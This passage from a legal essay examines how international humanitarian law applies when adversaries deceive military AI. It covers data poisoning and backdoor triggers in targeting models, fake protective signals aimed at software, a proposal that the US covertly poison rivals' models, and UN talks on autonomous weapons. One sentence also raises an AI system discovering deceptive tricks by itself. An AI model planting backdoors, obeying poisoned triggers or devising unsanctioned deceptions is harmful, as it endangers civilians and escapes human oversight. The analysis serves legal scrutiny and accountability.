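Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, takes a stricter view of the deployer's duties. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an attacker who can't anticipate a system's effects can't limit them as the law requires, and so breaks the law by using it, even if no civilian dies. On this view, withdrawing the system after it fails is not enough. Read strictly, the argument would rule out many image-recognition models for targeting, because nobody can predict how they will respond to every pattern.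 Human Rights Watch would probably accept that result, since it wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions.

The law requires only feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. But Human Rights Watch argues that an army can't choose a faster method of finding targets and then use the resulting hurry to justify poor checks. If that is right, an army whose reviewers had 20 seconds for each target couldn't defend itself by saying that the deception would have taken ten minutes to discover.

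### Proving what the adversary intended

All three tests depend on what the adversary wanted or knew, which may be impossible to prove. Kwik proposes inferring it from the technical features of the deception. He argues that a backdoor gives such precise control that the adversary almost certainly wanted the result. The inference is weaker if the trigger is something ordinary that a bystander might wear.

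The adversary's own computer files could be better evidence, because in a targeted attack the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. If "armed person" were listed in a file as the target label, that would show that the false label was deliberate. It wouldn't show that anyone wanted shoppers killed, so investigators would also need to know who handed out the bags and what they had been told. If the adversary had only tried to make the model less accurate, the files would contain no target label.

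Much of this evidence is likely to be secret or gone, and Kwik admits that an adversary's state of mind will often be hard to prove. He offers his test mainly to armies that want to obey the law and need to know whether they are about to carry out an attack. The test is reasonable for that purpose, but it doesn't help a prosecutor much.

### Can anyone betray a machine's trust?

Some deceptions are illegal even if they harm only soldiers. One is perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by feigning a legally protected status, such as that of a medic or a civilian. The deceiver must intend to betray the enemy's trust in that status. For example, a soldier commits perfidy by pretending to surrender and then shooting, but not by shooting from under a camouflage net.

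In 2024 Kwik considered soldiers whose sunglasses cause a poisoned system to classify them as civilians. He tentatively concluded that perfidy requires deceiving a human, because a machine only carries out its programming and can't be fooled. The case for perfidy would be stronger if the false label led a human operator to cancel a strike. On this view, whether the trick was perfidy might depend on whether a person had seen the false label, even if the same people were killed.

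Two years later, he and two other lawyers, Samuel White and Dora Velenczei, rejected that distinction in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2026). They imagine a surveillance system that detects a convoy. The vehicles send recognised humanitarian codes, move like an evacuation convoy, and match entries in a register of protected vehicles. The system labels the convoy as medical, so a second system withholds fire. The vehicles are in fact unmanned carriers, and minutes later they release armed drones that kill some of the defenders.

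White, Kwik and Velenczei think this deception is perfidy, even though no human believed the convoy was medical. They propose a functional test of whether the false signal made the person or machine behave as the law requires towards something protected. The machine doesn't need to believe anything. They argue that the ban exists to keep protective signals reliable enough for soldiers to obey, and that a false signal damages that reliability whether a person or a machine receives it.

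One definition of perfidy covers only deliberate deception by the people who design or direct a system. The deception must imitate a protected status, target the enemy's software, cause it to hold back, and exploit that restraint to harm people. The definition excludes tricks that an AI system discovers by itself and nobody foresaw. A government accused of perfidy might therefore claim that its system learned the trick without being told to. Investigators would need access to the system and its design records to test that claim.

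The main obstacle to the functional test is the treaty's wording. Article 37 refers to inviting an enemy's "confidence" and leading him "to believe" something, which seems to describe a human mind. A court might accept a broader reading when deciding whether a state broke the treaty, but hesitate to convict a soldier on that basis. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, requires judges to interpret the definitions of crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy.

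The disagreement matters less for the imaginary convoy than it first appears, because Article 38 of the protocol separately forbids the misuse of recognised protective emblems and signals, whether or not anyone believes them. It matters more when the adversary uses a pattern or a burst of radio noise that means nothing to a person but which software associates with medical vehicles. White, Kwik and Velenczei would treat this as perfidy too if the adversary had designed it to have that effect.

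A soldier may wear camouflage meant only to hide him from the software, which may instead classify him as an aid worker. Because perfidy requires an intent to betray, that accident shouldn't make his camouflage a crime.

Kwik also asks whether making software detect dozens of nonexistent civilians on a roof counts as using human shields. His first instinct is that it doesn't, because the ban exists to stop armies from endangering real people. He compares the deception to spreading a rumour that civilians live in the empty rooms beside an arms depot. But he accepts that lawyers could reasonably argue either way.

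### The compliance paradox

White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a "compliance paradox": the more reliably a system respects protective signs, the more reason an enemy has to fake them. If software spares 95 per cent of vehicles that send a medical signal, a disguised convoy gets through 95 times in 100. If it spares only 20 per cent, the disguise is far less useful, but four out of five real medical convoys lose their protection.

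Some lawyers have suggested that machines might be harder to deceive in this way because fear and pity don't affect them. White, Kwik and Velenczei reply that machines are vulnerable because they follow rules so consistently. An enemy can work out what makes a machine hold fire and then use the same trick against every copy.

Faking on that scale would quickly make the signal less trustworthy. Suppose 50 real medical convoys cross a region each month and an adversary sends five false ones. About 91 per cent of the signals are then genuine. If the trick works and the adversary sends 50 false convoys the next month, only half the signals are genuine, and commanders will be tempted to ignore all of them.

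The lawyers use the paradox to argue that the ban on perfidy must cover deceiving machines. If faking a status to fool software were lawful, armies would have a strong incentive to build systems that paid less attention to protective signals. A ban can reduce that incentive, but only if armies expect others to obey it or think they might be caught. The deployer therefore also needs ways to verify protective signals instead of ignoring them, such as digital signatures or a second sensor. It could also keep an unconfirmed medical convoy at a distance while someone checks it.

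### Poisoning before a war

IHL mostly applies once an armed conflict exists, but an adversary may poison a model years earlier. In *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (Articles of War, 2025), Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, proposes that the United States secretly poison the military AI of rivals such as China and Russia. He bases the proposal on Title 50 of the US Code, under which covert action requires the president's approval and notice to Congress. Title 50 is American law, so it doesn't settle whether international law allows such poisoning.

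Conti would apply the main principles of the law of war as policy, although they don't bind the United States in peacetime. Planners would target models that identify military vehicles and avoid those that support civilian services. They would also design triggers to work only in clearly defined military situations. He expects poisoning to make a rival distrust its software and therefore hesitate or return to slower human decisions.

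Conti recognises that a rival might keep using a damaged system. If the system then killed civilians, the rival might blame the United States, especially if it had found signs of tampering. Conti treats this partly as a problem of public opinion and suggests preparing a response in advance. But the rival might be right, because an operation meant to make software misidentify American vehicles could also make it misidentify buses, and the Americans would not be there to correct it.

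White argues in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026) that data poisoning is hard to confine to a military target. Civilian and military developers share and reuse data, so corrupted pictures intended for a targeting model might also reach a hospital or an aid organisation. He contrasts this with sabotaging an armoured vehicle's fuel, which has few consequences for civilians. Fuel also runs out, whereas it may be impossible to remove all the effects of poisoned data from a model.

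This objection to Conti's proposal applies most strongly to planting false pictures on public websites, where anyone might collect them. An insider who altered data in a closed military laboratory would create less risk for civilian developers, though the laboratory might still share its data or reuse the model elsewhere. Conti thinks using an insider would be the most effective method, but also the hardest and riskiest. The United States would also risk retaliation, and Conti considers it particularly vulnerable because its armed forces and contractors rely on open, commercial and foreign data.

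White thinks the law has a gap when an adversary poisons software in peacetime and the software kills someone during a war. IHL governs how the deployer used the software, but not the earlier poisoning. Human rights law may forbid some operations that foreseeably harm civilians, though it is difficult to apply to a state's actions abroad. Kwik's test doesn't close the gap, because an adversary that poisons a model years in advance can rarely foresee a particular death. However, if the adversary triggers a backdoor during the war, IHL applies to that new act.

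White would use the Martens Clause, a principle in the law of war since 1899, to ask whether harm was foreseeable, whether civilians depended on the data, and whether anyone could undo the damage. The clause leaves people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no treaty covers a case. Many lawyers think it applies only in armed conflict, as White acknowledges, and it provides no detailed rules. It may therefore support a political argument for restraint better than a victim's legal claim.

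### Where states stand

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. A group of government experts adopted its latest report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but says that changes demanded by states including Russia and the United States considerably weakened the text.

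Several of the deletions matter in cases of deception. The final report no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, which is when poisoning happens. It also drops references to reliability and predictability, which an adversarial input undermines, and to traceability, which investigators would need to show that someone had interfered.

In November the convention's members met in Geneva to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiations, according to the Singapore broadcaster CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so any member can block them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them. CNA's *States agree to UN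 talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the countries whose opposition weakened the outcome.

On 21 November the members agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate". The expert group may still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, pointing out that in a UN committee the month before, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

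Even a binding treaty might not cover software such as Maven. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention, which leaves out decision-support systems. States discussed military AI more broadly at informal UN exchanges in June 2026, and groups of them have signed declarations on using it responsibly. Human Rights Watch considers the declarations' language too vague and fears that it obscures states' existing duties.

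The UN talks on autonomous weapons have addressed deception mainly as a security problem for the deployer. In 2019 states adopted guiding principles, including one that countries developing or acquiring such weapons should consider safeguards against hacking and data spoofing. The principle isn't binding and doesn't cover the adversary's obligations to civilians. Published accounts of the September report and the November agreement mention no rule on those obligations. The expert group could propose one during the next two years, but adopting it would again require consensus.
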